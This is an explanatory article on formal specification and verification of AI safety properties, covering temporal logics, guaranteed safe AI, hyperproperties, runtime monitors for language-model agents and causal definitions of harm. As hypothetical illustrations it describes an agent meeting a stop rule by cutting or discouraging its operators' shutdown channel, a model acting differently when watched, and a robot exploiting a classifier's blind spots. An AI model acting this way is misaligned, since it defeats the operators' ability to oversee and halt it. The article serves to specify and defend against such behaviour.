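# Formal specification of AI safety properties and how specifications are revised

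## What is a formal specification, and what does checking it prove?

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers write one so that a machine can check a design against it. Formal specification is part of formal methods, a field of computer science that treats specifying, designing and verifying systems as mathematics. Chip designers use these methods routinely, and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) asked what it would take to apply formal methods to systems built on machine learning.

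The advantage of a proof is that it covers every run the mathematical description allows, not only the runs a tester tried. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) argues for proving programs in which several processes run at once, because their steps can interleave in too many ways to test and an unproved program will probably contain subtle errors.

### From a wish to a formula

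The operators of an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task, may want it to stop when they tell it to. This is a safety requirement, an informal statement of what people want from a system. To turn it into a specification, somebody has to define the terms it will use.

The *system* is the thing being examined, here the agent. The *environment* is whatever the system interacts with, here the operators, the channel that carries their stop requests, and the computers the agent works on. A *state* is a snapshot of both at one moment, and a *trace* records one run as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Theorists usually treat traces as infinite, with a run that ends repeating its last state forever, as in Alpern and Schneider (1985), *Defining Liveness*. A *predicate* is a basic term that is either true or false in each state. Only two are needed here. *Request* is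 true in a state where a stop request arrives, and *halted* is true in a state where the agent has stopped.

The operators' wish might then become the rule "whenever a stop request arrives, the agent halts within five steps". In linear temporal logic, one of several families of formal language for such rules, it reads:

G (request → F≤5 halted)

G means "at every point of the trace", the arrow means "if … then", and F≤5 means "now or in one of the next five states". The whole formula means that for every position i, if *request* is true in sᵢ, then *halted* is true in at least one of the states from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₅. The formula divides all conceivable traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not. In this field, a *property* is a set of traces, and a specification picks out one such set. Whoever wrote this specification had to decide matters that the wish left open, such as how many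 steps to allow and what counts as having halted.

### What the machine checks

Seshia and colleagues describe the standard procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, S, a model of the environment, E, and a property, Φ, and answers yes or no to one question: does S satisfy Φ in E? Yes means that every trace S can produce when it runs in E belongs to the set Φ. A no usually comes with an error trace, a run that shows how the violation happens. (Toolmakers also call this a counterexample, a word that in arguments about definitions means something else: a case that the definition classifies wrongly.)

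One kind of verifier, the model checker, searches every state that the combined model of agent and environment can reach. For the stop rule, it would count the steps since the oldest unanswered request and look for a reachable state in which that count is five and the agent is still running. If it finds one, the path to that state is the error trace. If it checks every reachable state without finding one, the model satisfies the rule. Large models are hard to check because the number of possible states grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty on-off variables already give more than a million combinations.

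A proof assistant instead checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. A person, or now often an AI system, writes the proof in a formal language. This method also works for models with infinitely many states, where a search through every state would never end. But someone has to find the proof, and failing to find one doesn't show whether the property holds, because the tool returns no error trace.

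*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small component called the kernel must accept every proof. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Within about a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People could therefore know that even a proof this long was valid without following its argument.

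A check is only as reliable as the checker. During 2026, AI models became very effective at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes four kernels added in response. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own consistency. The official kernel checked that proof, and the proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Some assumptions of this kind always remain, but they are reduced to a few that many people can inspect.

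### Safety and liveness in the strict sense

Here is a run that breaks the stop rule. The request arrives in s₂, and the agent carries on.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| halted | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The five steps end at s₇, so an agent that halts in s₈ is one step too late, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation.

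By contrast, an observer can never see an agent break the rule "the agent eventually halts", or F halted, because only an infinite run can violate it. Even if the agent has worked for a million steps, it might halt on the next one.

Lamport introduced the two names for this contrast in 1977. A safety property states that something will not happen, a liveness property that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider made both exact:

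- P is a *safety property* if every trace that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation satisfies P. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls such a beginning a bad prefix. The eight states in the table are one.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P.

The stop rule is a safety property because it has a deadline. If the operators dropped the deadline and required only that a halt eventually follow every request, the rule would be a liveness property, and no log of the agent's behaviour, however long, could prove a breach. A rule with a deadline of five million steps would be a poor one, but still a safety property.

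Many rules are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. "The agent deletes no files before it halts, and it does halt" combines one of each, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is such a combination. Given a property P, let C be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L consist of P together with every trace outside C. The traces that C and L share are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because any finite beginning of a trace can continue into L, either through a continuation in P or, if there is none, through any continuation at all, since all of them are then outside C.

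Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b messages, and another takes them out. The proof shows that the number of messages starts at zero and that no step of either process can push it below zero or above b. For the stop rule, the invariant would include "no unanswered request is five steps old". To prove a liveness property, one typically looks for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of tasks left before the agent shuts down.

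AI researchers use the word "safety" in a far broader sense than the strict logical one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use it to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form. A property can therefore meet one definition and not the other. "The agent never prints the letter e" is a safety property in the strict sense, but it has no bearing on anyone's safety. "The agent eventually reports every fault it finds" could matter a great deal, but it is a liveness property.

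### The loophole in the stop rule

The stop rule is a conditional, so it is true whenever its first half is false. An agent can therefore satisfy it at every point of every run by cutting the channel before anyone can send a request. Its operators would object strongly, but a verifier would correctly report that the agent satisfies the rule. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, which means meeting a rule only because the situation it governs never arises. Engineers have ways of detecting it, but only if someone thinks to check for it.

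A system can satisfy its specification in an unintended way without malice or great intelligence. In reactive synthesis, software automatically builds a controller from a specification of the form "if the environment meets assumption A, the system delivers guarantee G". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) warns that a system may fulfil such a specification by forcing the environment to violate A. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that do this.

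Their example is a maze of six cells. A robot must keep visiting two opposite corners forever, and it shares the maze with a second robot that the designers do not control. The designers assume that the second robot also keeps visiting its own two corners, since otherwise it could park in the middle and block everything. A sensible strategy is to wait until the other robot has moved on and then pass. A tool called slugs instead computed a strategy of occupying one of the other robot's corners, or the middle passage, and staying there. The other robot can then never complete its rounds, so the assumption is false and the controlled robot meets its specification without doing its job.

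Majumdar and colleagues also require that, after any finite beginning of a run, the environment still has some way of meeting its assumptions. They show that no property, in the sense of a set of traces, can express this requirement. The stop rule has the same problem, because whether a request *could* have arrived depends on runs that did not take place, and a single trace records only the run that did. A trace without requests looks the same whether the operators were content or the agent had cut the channel. Adding a predicate for the operators' attempts and requiring that every attempt get through would not be enough, because an agent that talks the operators out of trying would still comply.

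### Verification and validation

The verifier worked correctly in both cases. It did *verification*, which is checking that a system meets its specification. The failure was in *validation*, which is checking that the specification expresses what people meant.

Mathematicians who use Lean face the same division. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a page in The Lean Language Reference, cautions that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Somebody formalises Fermat's Last Theorem as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and is not Fermat's theorem.

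An expert catches that one at a glance because it is only two lines long. Other statements are much harder to inspect. As of November 2026, a proposed Lean formulation of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Of 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

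There was more reason to trust the Riemann proof. Its statement came from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib, well before anyone had a proof to tailor it to.

Definitions are harder to vet when the notions they capture are less settled than prime numbers. Alpern and Schneider wrote that it "seems naive" to hope for a proof that their definitions of safety and liveness are correct, because good things and bad things are not well-defined concepts. Instead, they tested candidate definitions on cases. One candidate for liveness required that any trace satisfying the property still satisfy it when attached to any finite beginning. "Every request eventually gets a response" fails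 that test. A trace with no requests and no responses satisfies the rule, but adding a beginning that consists of one request produces a trace that violates it. They rejected the candidate because liveness plainly ought to cover this kind of rule. Harm and deception, which an AI specification might have to mention, are much vaguer than liveness.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for applying all this to AI is the one that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, and they point to ChatGPT, whose precautions users got round within a day of its release after months of evaluation. Their proposal has three parts:

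- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Formally, the AI system is a policy π, which turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state, because the designers may not know the true probabilities and the guarantee should then hold for every distribution they cannot rule out. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes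 or estimates ψ(π, m). The system passes if the result lies in a permissible range. For the stop rule, ψ could be the lowest probability, under any distributions m allows, that a run satisfies the formula, and the permissible range could be 0.9999 and above.

This extends the earlier judgement by replacing the environment E with the world model m, and the yes-or-no answer with a number. The world model matters more than E usually does, because engineers can read "halted" off the agent itself, but whether a person is harmed depends on what the agent's output causes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and there is serious doubt about whether anyone can build such a model for open-ended settings.

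Any such guarantee is relative to the specification ψ and the world model m. If m leaves out the agent's ability to cut the operators' channel, the verifier can give a perfect score to an agent that will cut it. If m includes that ability but the stop rule is unchanged, the score is still perfect, because cutting the channel satisfies the rule. Observation can correct a world model, and a proof checker can catch a faulty proof, but a specification can only be judged against what people want. People have to make that judgment themselves, because a proof can be correct even when the specification is wrong.

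## Which safety requirements can be written in which formal languages?

The stop rule can be written in one line of linear temporal logic, but the requirement that the operators must always be *able* to send a stop request cannot, because it concerns runs that did not take place. More expressive formal languages tend to make checking harder or to need a more detailed model of the world, so anyone who formalises a safety requirement has to work out which language it needs.

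### Order and time

Linear temporal logic builds formulas from predicates, the connectives "not" and "and", and two temporal operators, X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, defines G, F and a weaker form of "until", W, as abbreviations of these. Suppose an agent answers customers' questions, and its operators want no customer data to leave the company unchecked. They might write:

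G (read → (¬send W approved))

The formula requires that whenever the agent reads customer records, it sends no email from then on until somebody approves. If nobody ever approves, it never sends one. Replacing W with U would also require an approval to arrive eventually, which is a liveness requirement.

Agents finish their tasks, so researchers who monitor them often use a version of the logic defined on finite traces. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) relies on a standard result that every formula in this version compiles into a finite automaton. The automaton reads a trace one state at a time and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The automaton for the email rule needs only three conditions. It starts in "clear", moves to "pending" when the agent reads records, returns to "clear" on approval, and moves to "violated" if the agent sends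 an email while approval is pending.

The logic constrains the order of events but not the time between them, as *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes. The five steps of the stop rule might take a millisecond or a day. Metric temporal logic adds time bounds, so G (request → F[0,2] halted) means "whenever a stop request arrives, the agent halts within two seconds".

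Signal temporal logic goes further and works with quantities that vary over time, such as speed or distance. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, use it to specify an automatic emergency brake:

G (moving → distance > Δ)

This reads "at all times, if the car is moving, its distance from surrounding objects is greater than Δ".

Because the predicates compare numbers, a checker can also compute by how much a run satisfies or violates a rule. For example, if the rule is "the distance is always at least 2 metres" and a run has distances of 5, 3.1 and 2.4 metres, the distances exceed the minimum by 3, 1.1 and 0.4 metres. The margin for an "always" rule is the smallest of these values, 0.4 metres, because the rule must hold even at the run's worst moment. If the last distance were 1.7 metres, the margin would be −0.3 metres and the run would violate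 the rule. For an "eventually" rule, the margin is the largest value instead. Engineers can search for violations in a simulator by changing the conditions in whichever direction shrinks the margin. The margin is harder to interpret when a rule combines metres with seconds, because the checker then picks the smaller of two numbers that have no common scale.

Plain temporal logic cannot express some ordinary engineering requirements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window. Calculating this rate requires counting and dividing, so the requirement needs a language with arithmetic.

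### Possibility and probability

A stop rule that an agent can satisfy by cutting the operators' channel needs a companion rule about what remains possible. Computation tree logic can express one, because it treats the future as a branching tree and has operators for "on every continuation" (A) and "on some continuation" (E):

AG EF request

A formula can require that, from every reachable state, some continuation leads to a state in which a stop request arrives. An agent that permanently cuts the channel for stop requests violates this formula. The formula is still weak, because a single continuation is enough, however improbable. An agent that persuades its operators never to use the channel satisfies it as long as the model contains one future in which they change their minds.

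Probabilistic computation tree logic replaces "some" and "every" with numerical bounds:

P≤0.001 [F harm]

The requirement is that a run has a probability of at most 0.001 of ever reaching a state in which somebody comes to harm. To check this, software treats the probability of reaching harm from each state as an unknown and solves one equation per state. Consider an agent that at each step finishes its task with probability 0.1, causes harm with probability 0.0001, and otherwise continues. Its probability x of ever causing harm satisfies x = 0.0001 + 0.8999x, which gives x ≈ 0.000999, so the agent narrowly meets the requirement.

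If the same agent never finishes, the equation becomes x = 0.0001 + 0.9999x, and x is 1. Any constant risk per step, however small, makes harm certain in an endless run. For a system that operates indefinitely, the author therefore has to specify a time period as well as a probability. At this level of risk, the agent could meet the bound of 0.001 for only ten steps. Someone also has to estimate the 0.0001, and the accuracy of the result depends on that estimate. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies a version of this logic with limited horizons to the text that language models produce.

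### Comparing several runs

A language model might behave well when its input suggests that somebody is watching, and differently when it does not. Developers would like to require that the model answer the same way in both cases. Inspecting a single run cannot show whether the model meets this requirement, because the requirement is about how different runs compare.

Requirements of this kind are *hyperproperties*. A property is a set of traces and applies to each trace separately, whereas a hyperproperty is a condition on the system's whole set of traces. A property cannot express consistency. Suppose that in trace *a* the model receives a task with signs of being watched and refuses it, and in trace *b* it receives the same task without those signs and carries it out. A system that only produces *a* is consistent, and so is one that only produces *b*. Any property that accepts both systems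 must contain both traces, so it also accepts a system that produces both, which is the inconsistent behaviour the developers wanted to exclude.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" and "for some run" to linear temporal logic. A formula for the requirement could follow the pattern that computer security uses for noninterference and related properties:

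∀π ∀π′. G (taskπ ↔ taskπ′) → G (answerπ ↔ answerπ′)

For any two runs π and π′, if the task is the same throughout, then the answer is the same throughout. Here "task" means everything in the input except signs that the system is being watched. The formula is useful only if its author can say what those signs are.

A checker can handle a formula like this with a moderate amount of computation, in effect by running two copies of the model side by side. Checking takes much more computation when a formula mixes the two kinds of quantifier, as in "for every run there is another run such that …". Finkbeiner reports that each further switch between "for all" and "for some" adds another exponential to the complexity of checking.

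Language models usually sample their answers at random, so two runs on identical inputs can differ, and the formula above would reject nearly every model. A usable version would compare probabilities, for instance by requiring that the chance of a refusal differ by no more than one percentage point. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) observes that the usual logics for hyperproperties often cannot express such quantities, and proposes a new one that can.

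### What would have happened otherwise

A bank may have to show that an applicant's ethnicity did not influence its decision on a loan. It could check that any two applicants who differ only in ethnicity get the same decision, which is a hyperproperty. But if ethnicity affects where people live and the system relies on postcodes, this check misses that influence because it only compares applicants with the same postcode.

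A counterfactual query asks instead what the decision would have been for this applicant if one fact had been different and its consequences had followed:

decision[group := a] = decision[group := b]

Seshia and colleagues catalogue a notion of fairness under which a loan decision must be the same whether we set the applicant's group to *a* or to *b* and recompute everything that depends on it. This property requires a causal model, which is a mathematical account of which facts depend on which. Records of past loans alone are generally not enough to establish one. Causal definitions of harm have the same structure, since they compare what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened.

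### What reward functions leave out

Developers often state what they want from an AI system as a reward function instead of a formula. In reinforcement learning, this function assigns a number to each step based on the state and action, and developers train a policy to achieve a high expected total, with later rewards counting for less. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that reward functions typically cannot express probabilistic temporal properties, counterfactual queries or hyperproperties.

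Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single reward function can capture instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state" in every environment, although in any one known environment some reward function ranks all policies as the instruction does. Suppose two buildings each contain a vault where a robot can do a useful errand. The vault door opens from the inside in one building and locks for good in the other. One robot enters the vault, does the errand and stays there, while another never goes in. Under the instruction, going in is better where the door opens, and staying out is better where it locks. But each robot goes through the same states and actions in both buildings, so any reward function gives it the same total in both and therefore ranks the two robots the same way in both.

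A designer who knows the building could penalise entering a vault that locks. Skalse and Abate object that this means listing by hand every state from which return is possible, when much of the point of reinforcement learning is to cope with unknown environments. Their objection is weaker for guaranteed safe AI, which needs a world model anyway. Even there, each correction to the model would require a new reward function, while the formula AG EF start could stay the same.

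The result also depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward function to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to distinguish between the imperfect ones it does find. If the intended policy only had to be ranked best, some reward function would suffice for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

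Reward functions have similar trouble with the requirement that a model behave the same whether or not it is watched. Suppose half the inputs contain signs of observation, and the model can either refuse or comply in each half. Its expected reward is the average of its scores in the two halves. The two consistent policies, always refusing and always complying, have the same total expected reward as the two inconsistent ones, because both totals include the same four scores. No reward function can therefore rank both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) adapts an earlier proof about this "XOR" pattern to several other ways of stating objectives.

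They compare 17 such formalisms. An operator may want the probability of some outcome to reach a certain level and be indifferent to anything beyond it. They show that no method that scores individual runs and averages the scores can express this preference, because the average is linear in the probability and so cannot level off at the threshold. The bound P≤0.001 is a threshold requirement of the same kind. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it important that a system can completely satisfy its specification, because this relieves the pressure to optimise further.

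Logic also has a disadvantage, because a formula of linear temporal logic is either true or false of a run. In a deterministic environment, it therefore cannot rank even three deterministic policies as good, better and best. Training needs such gradations to improve a poor policy. Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the formalisms they studied is both very expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

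### Terms whose meaning a network has learned

All these languages need some outside method to determine whether each predicate is true. "Halted" is easy to compute, but nobody has a formula that determines from the pixels of a camera image whether it shows a person. For predicates like this, an author can use a neural network. A rule for a warehouse robot might be G (person_near → slow), or "whenever a person is near, the robot moves slowly", with an image classifier determining whether *person_near* is true.

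A verifier can still prove that the robot slows down whenever the classifier's output is "yes", but whether the output is "yes" whenever a person is near is an empirical question outside the proof. If the classifier overlooks one person in 200, a robot that provably meets its specification can still approach that person at full speed. A robot that plans its own routes may do worse than the test figures suggest. If it looks for the fastest route, it may come to favour positions from which the classifier fails to detect people, because the rule permits full speed there. Dalrymple and colleagues warn more generally that a proxy can track the intended notion well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises against it.

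Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to formally specify a task that imitates human perception. They suggest specifying the whole system that contains the perception component instead, because that system often has a clear purpose. The braking rule, for example, refers to the actual distance between the car and other objects, not to images, so the network's labelling errors matter only if they lead the car to violate the rule.

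The drawback is that the verifier now has to examine the car, the network and the traffic together. Engineers normally verify large systems by proving properties of each part and combining the results, but here the network has no specification of its own. Seshia and colleagues can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the braking rule, but they describe these as guidance on where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network.

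The approach also needs a larger system with a purpose that somebody can define. A network that decides on loans is itself the whole system, so there is no larger one to specify. For a chatbot, the larger system includes its readers and what they do with its advice, and "no reader comes to harm" is no easier to define than "no answer is harmful". Wing (2020) adds in *Trustworthy AI* that some desirable properties, such as transparency or ethical conduct, may not be formalisable, and that only formalised properties can be verified.

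### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rate the ways of creating a safety specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | What serves as the specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A developer releases a model without stating what it must not do |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges | Raters score a chatbot's answers for harmfulness |
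| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | An agent's instructions tell it never to delete files without asking |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | The stop rule, or the braking rule |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with learned terms | The warehouse rule with its image classifier |
| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and people audit | A model drafts access rules, and a reviewer checks each one |
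| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm that applies in any setting |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | None exists |

The condition "if it succeeded" matters because a correct level 3 rule about braking distances protects people better than an incorrect level 6 definition of harm.

Engineers of automated controllers routinely work at level 3. Rules for language-model agents are split between levels 2 and 3, depending largely on who writes them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that ordinary users mostly write their policies in natural language, which the model must interpret and obey. Developers can also use deterministic rules, which separate software applies without consulting the model. Several coding agents already ship with such rules, for example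 as lists of forbidden commands.

### Rule languages for AI agents

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will always choose acceptable actions, but a monitor can check each action just before the agent carries it out. This works for safety properties in the strict sense, because the monitor can stop the action that would break the rule.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the predicates to check, and what to do if all of them are true. In the main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers a rule that asks the user for confirmation if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. The software hooks into the agent's loop of planning, acting and observing,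 and evaluates the rules before an action takes effect, after the agent observes a result, and when the agent finishes.

The authors tested it on three kinds of agent, with rules that they wrote by hand:

- *Code.* They gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. By the counts they publish, it tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. In two categories, with 58 programs between them, no rule fired, and the authors found that the code did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Without those categories the share is 91%, in line with their headline figure of over 90%. The authors also played the part of the user and let 58 of the 333 flagged programs through as harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.
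- *Household tasks.* Without rules, an agent that controls a robot arm completed up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.
- *Driving.* The rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios in which an automated car had broken a traffic law or become stuck.

Evaluating the predicates took less than three milliseconds on average, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds for a task.

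These are good results for a lightweight mechanism, but the authors wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. The tests show that somebody who knows a danger can usually write a rule against it, but they reveal much less about dangers that nobody has listed. The predicates are also cruder than their names suggest. One proposed check for file deletion searches the agent's code for a particular command, so a program that deletes files by other means would pass. The rule against pouring liquids is more cautious because it lets the robot pour only onto listed objects, such as houseplants.

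AgentSpec has no temporal operators. A predicate may inspect the history of the run, but its author has to program that inspection separately. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the rules in current defences mostly examine one pending action and at most a flag set earlier, so they cannot readily express a policy that spans several steps, like the email rule. Newer systems address this. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that translates temporal rules into logical constraints and checks them while the model is still generating its next action, so that the model never outputs a forbidden action. ProbGuard, by members of the AgentSpec group (cited in *Tether*, 2026), uses probabilistic prediction to anticipate trouble. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) covers agents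 that run in several places at once and includes a Lean proof that its monitor is correct.

More expressive rules are not automatically better. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic temporal rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. The systems are also hard to compare, because developers tend to introduce each one with their own benchmark. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) makes this criticism, and it found no significant effect when it measured similar checks on an existing benchmark.

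Writing rules by hand is slow, and developers increasingly have language models draft them. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, which later models have long since surpassed, write such rules. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow and protected only the files that appeared in the examples, while others were too broad. For instance, the model turned the guideline "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering plants.

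Recent systems add a checking stage. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), one model translates written policies into an access-control language and another criticises the result. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. *Soteria* (2026) translates company policies, such as an airline's cancellation terms, then validates the translations, and its developers add missing cases by hand. Such systems reach level 5 only if people actually audit every part.

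An audit that compares the rules with the written policy will not find gaps in the policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) notes that all these enforcement systems assume the specification is complete and correct, and if it is flawed, they faithfully enforce the flawed version. If an airline's terms omit a type of ticket, a perfect translation omits it too, and the monitor enforces the incomplete rules on every customer who holds that ticket.

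## How have harm and deception been defined formally?

An airline can fix incomplete terms by adding the missing ticket type. A rule that an agent must not harm or deceive customers is harder to write because its author must first define harm and deception. The most developed definitions of both use causal models, as does the counterfactual rule for fair loan decisions.

### Structural causal models

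A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that specify how some of the variables depend on others. Suppose a doctor gives every patient a drug that kills anyone who is allergic to it. We can describe this with three variables, where A is 1 if the patient is allergic, D is 1 if the doctor gives the drug, and S is 1 if the patient survives. The equations are D = 1 and S = 1 − A·D. A is *exogenous* because factors outside the model determine it, while D and S are *endogenous* because the equations determine them.

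Suppose a patient takes the drug and dies. To work out what would have happened without the drug, one first infers from the death that A = 1. One then replaces the equation D = 1 with D = 0, a change known as an *intervention*, and recomputes S while keeping A = 1. The result is S = 1, so this patient would have survived.

### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add two things to such a model. One is a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome, which expresses how good it is for the person concerned. The other is a default utility d, the level that the person could normally expect. An event X = x, typically an action, then harms the person if it meets two conditions:

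- *H1.* The actual outcome o is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- *H2.* There is an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

Here, an event X = x "caused" an outcome o if three conditions hold. First, the event and the outcome both occurred. Second, if X had been x′ while some chosen set of other variables kept their actual values, the outcome would have been o′. Third, the event contains no superfluous parts. When the chosen set is empty, the second condition is the "but-for" test, which checks whether the outcome would have been different without the event.

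A third condition, H3, separates *strict harm* from harm. It requires that the alternative x′, with nothing else held fixed, would have turned out at least as well for the person as what actually happened. In the drug example, all three conditions hold if the default is survival.

### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what a default action ā would have produced. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y. For a finite number of outcomes, the harm is

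h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced for this same person. Each term is the utility the person lost by not getting y*, or zero if they lost nothing, multiplied by the probability of y* given what actually happened. The predicted harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

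The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% recovery rate. In the causal model, half of all patients are robust enough to recover untreated, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. The two traits are independent, so 10% of patients have both, and treatment 2 kills these patients even though they would have survived untreated.

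| | Recover | Die, but would have lived untreated | Recover, but would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |

When no treatment is the default action, the middle column shows the expected harm and the last column shows the expected benefit. Benefit minus harm is 30 points in both rows, the same as the gain in the recovery rate. Richens and colleagues prove that the two are always equal, which is why an agent that only maximises recoveries is indifferent between the two treatments. They report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

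The 10% figure assumes that robustness and allergy are independent. If no robust patient were allergic, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if every allergic patient were robust, it would harm 20%. A trial that compared recovery rates would give the same result in all three cases. Ordinary outcome data therefore cannot determine how much harm, in this sense, a treatment causes, though they can set an upper limit on it.

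An agent can take harm into account by maximising U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ sets how strongly the agent should avoid harm. Richens and colleagues applied this to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data. The best dose fell from 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 to 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the top of the range, a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by 2%.

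They also prove that for any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, as most reward functions do, some change in how outcomes arise would make it favour needless harm, even if the agent retrains after the change. This holds as long as the person's utility depends enough on the outcome. Harm is needless if another action would have had at least the same expected utility and caused less expected harm. The theorem does not show how likely such a change is in practice.

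### Three hard cases

In an example about failing to help, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a simple but-for comparison counts this as harm. With a default utility, it is not harm if Robin would normally expect to have no clubs, because H1 fails. With a default action of keeping the clubs, it is not harm either, because that is what Batman did. Both approaches do count it as harm if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season.

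Some harms would have happened anyway, as when Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Alice surely still harmed Bob. The default-utility definition counts this as harm because it allows Eve's actual behaviour to be held fixed. Eve did not steal the clubs, and if Alice had not either, Bob would still have them. The default-action formula gives zero harm, so Richens and colleagues offer a variant that counts only an action's effects along chosen causal paths. Leaving out the path through Eve gives the expected answer. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever chooses the paths can tailor the result.

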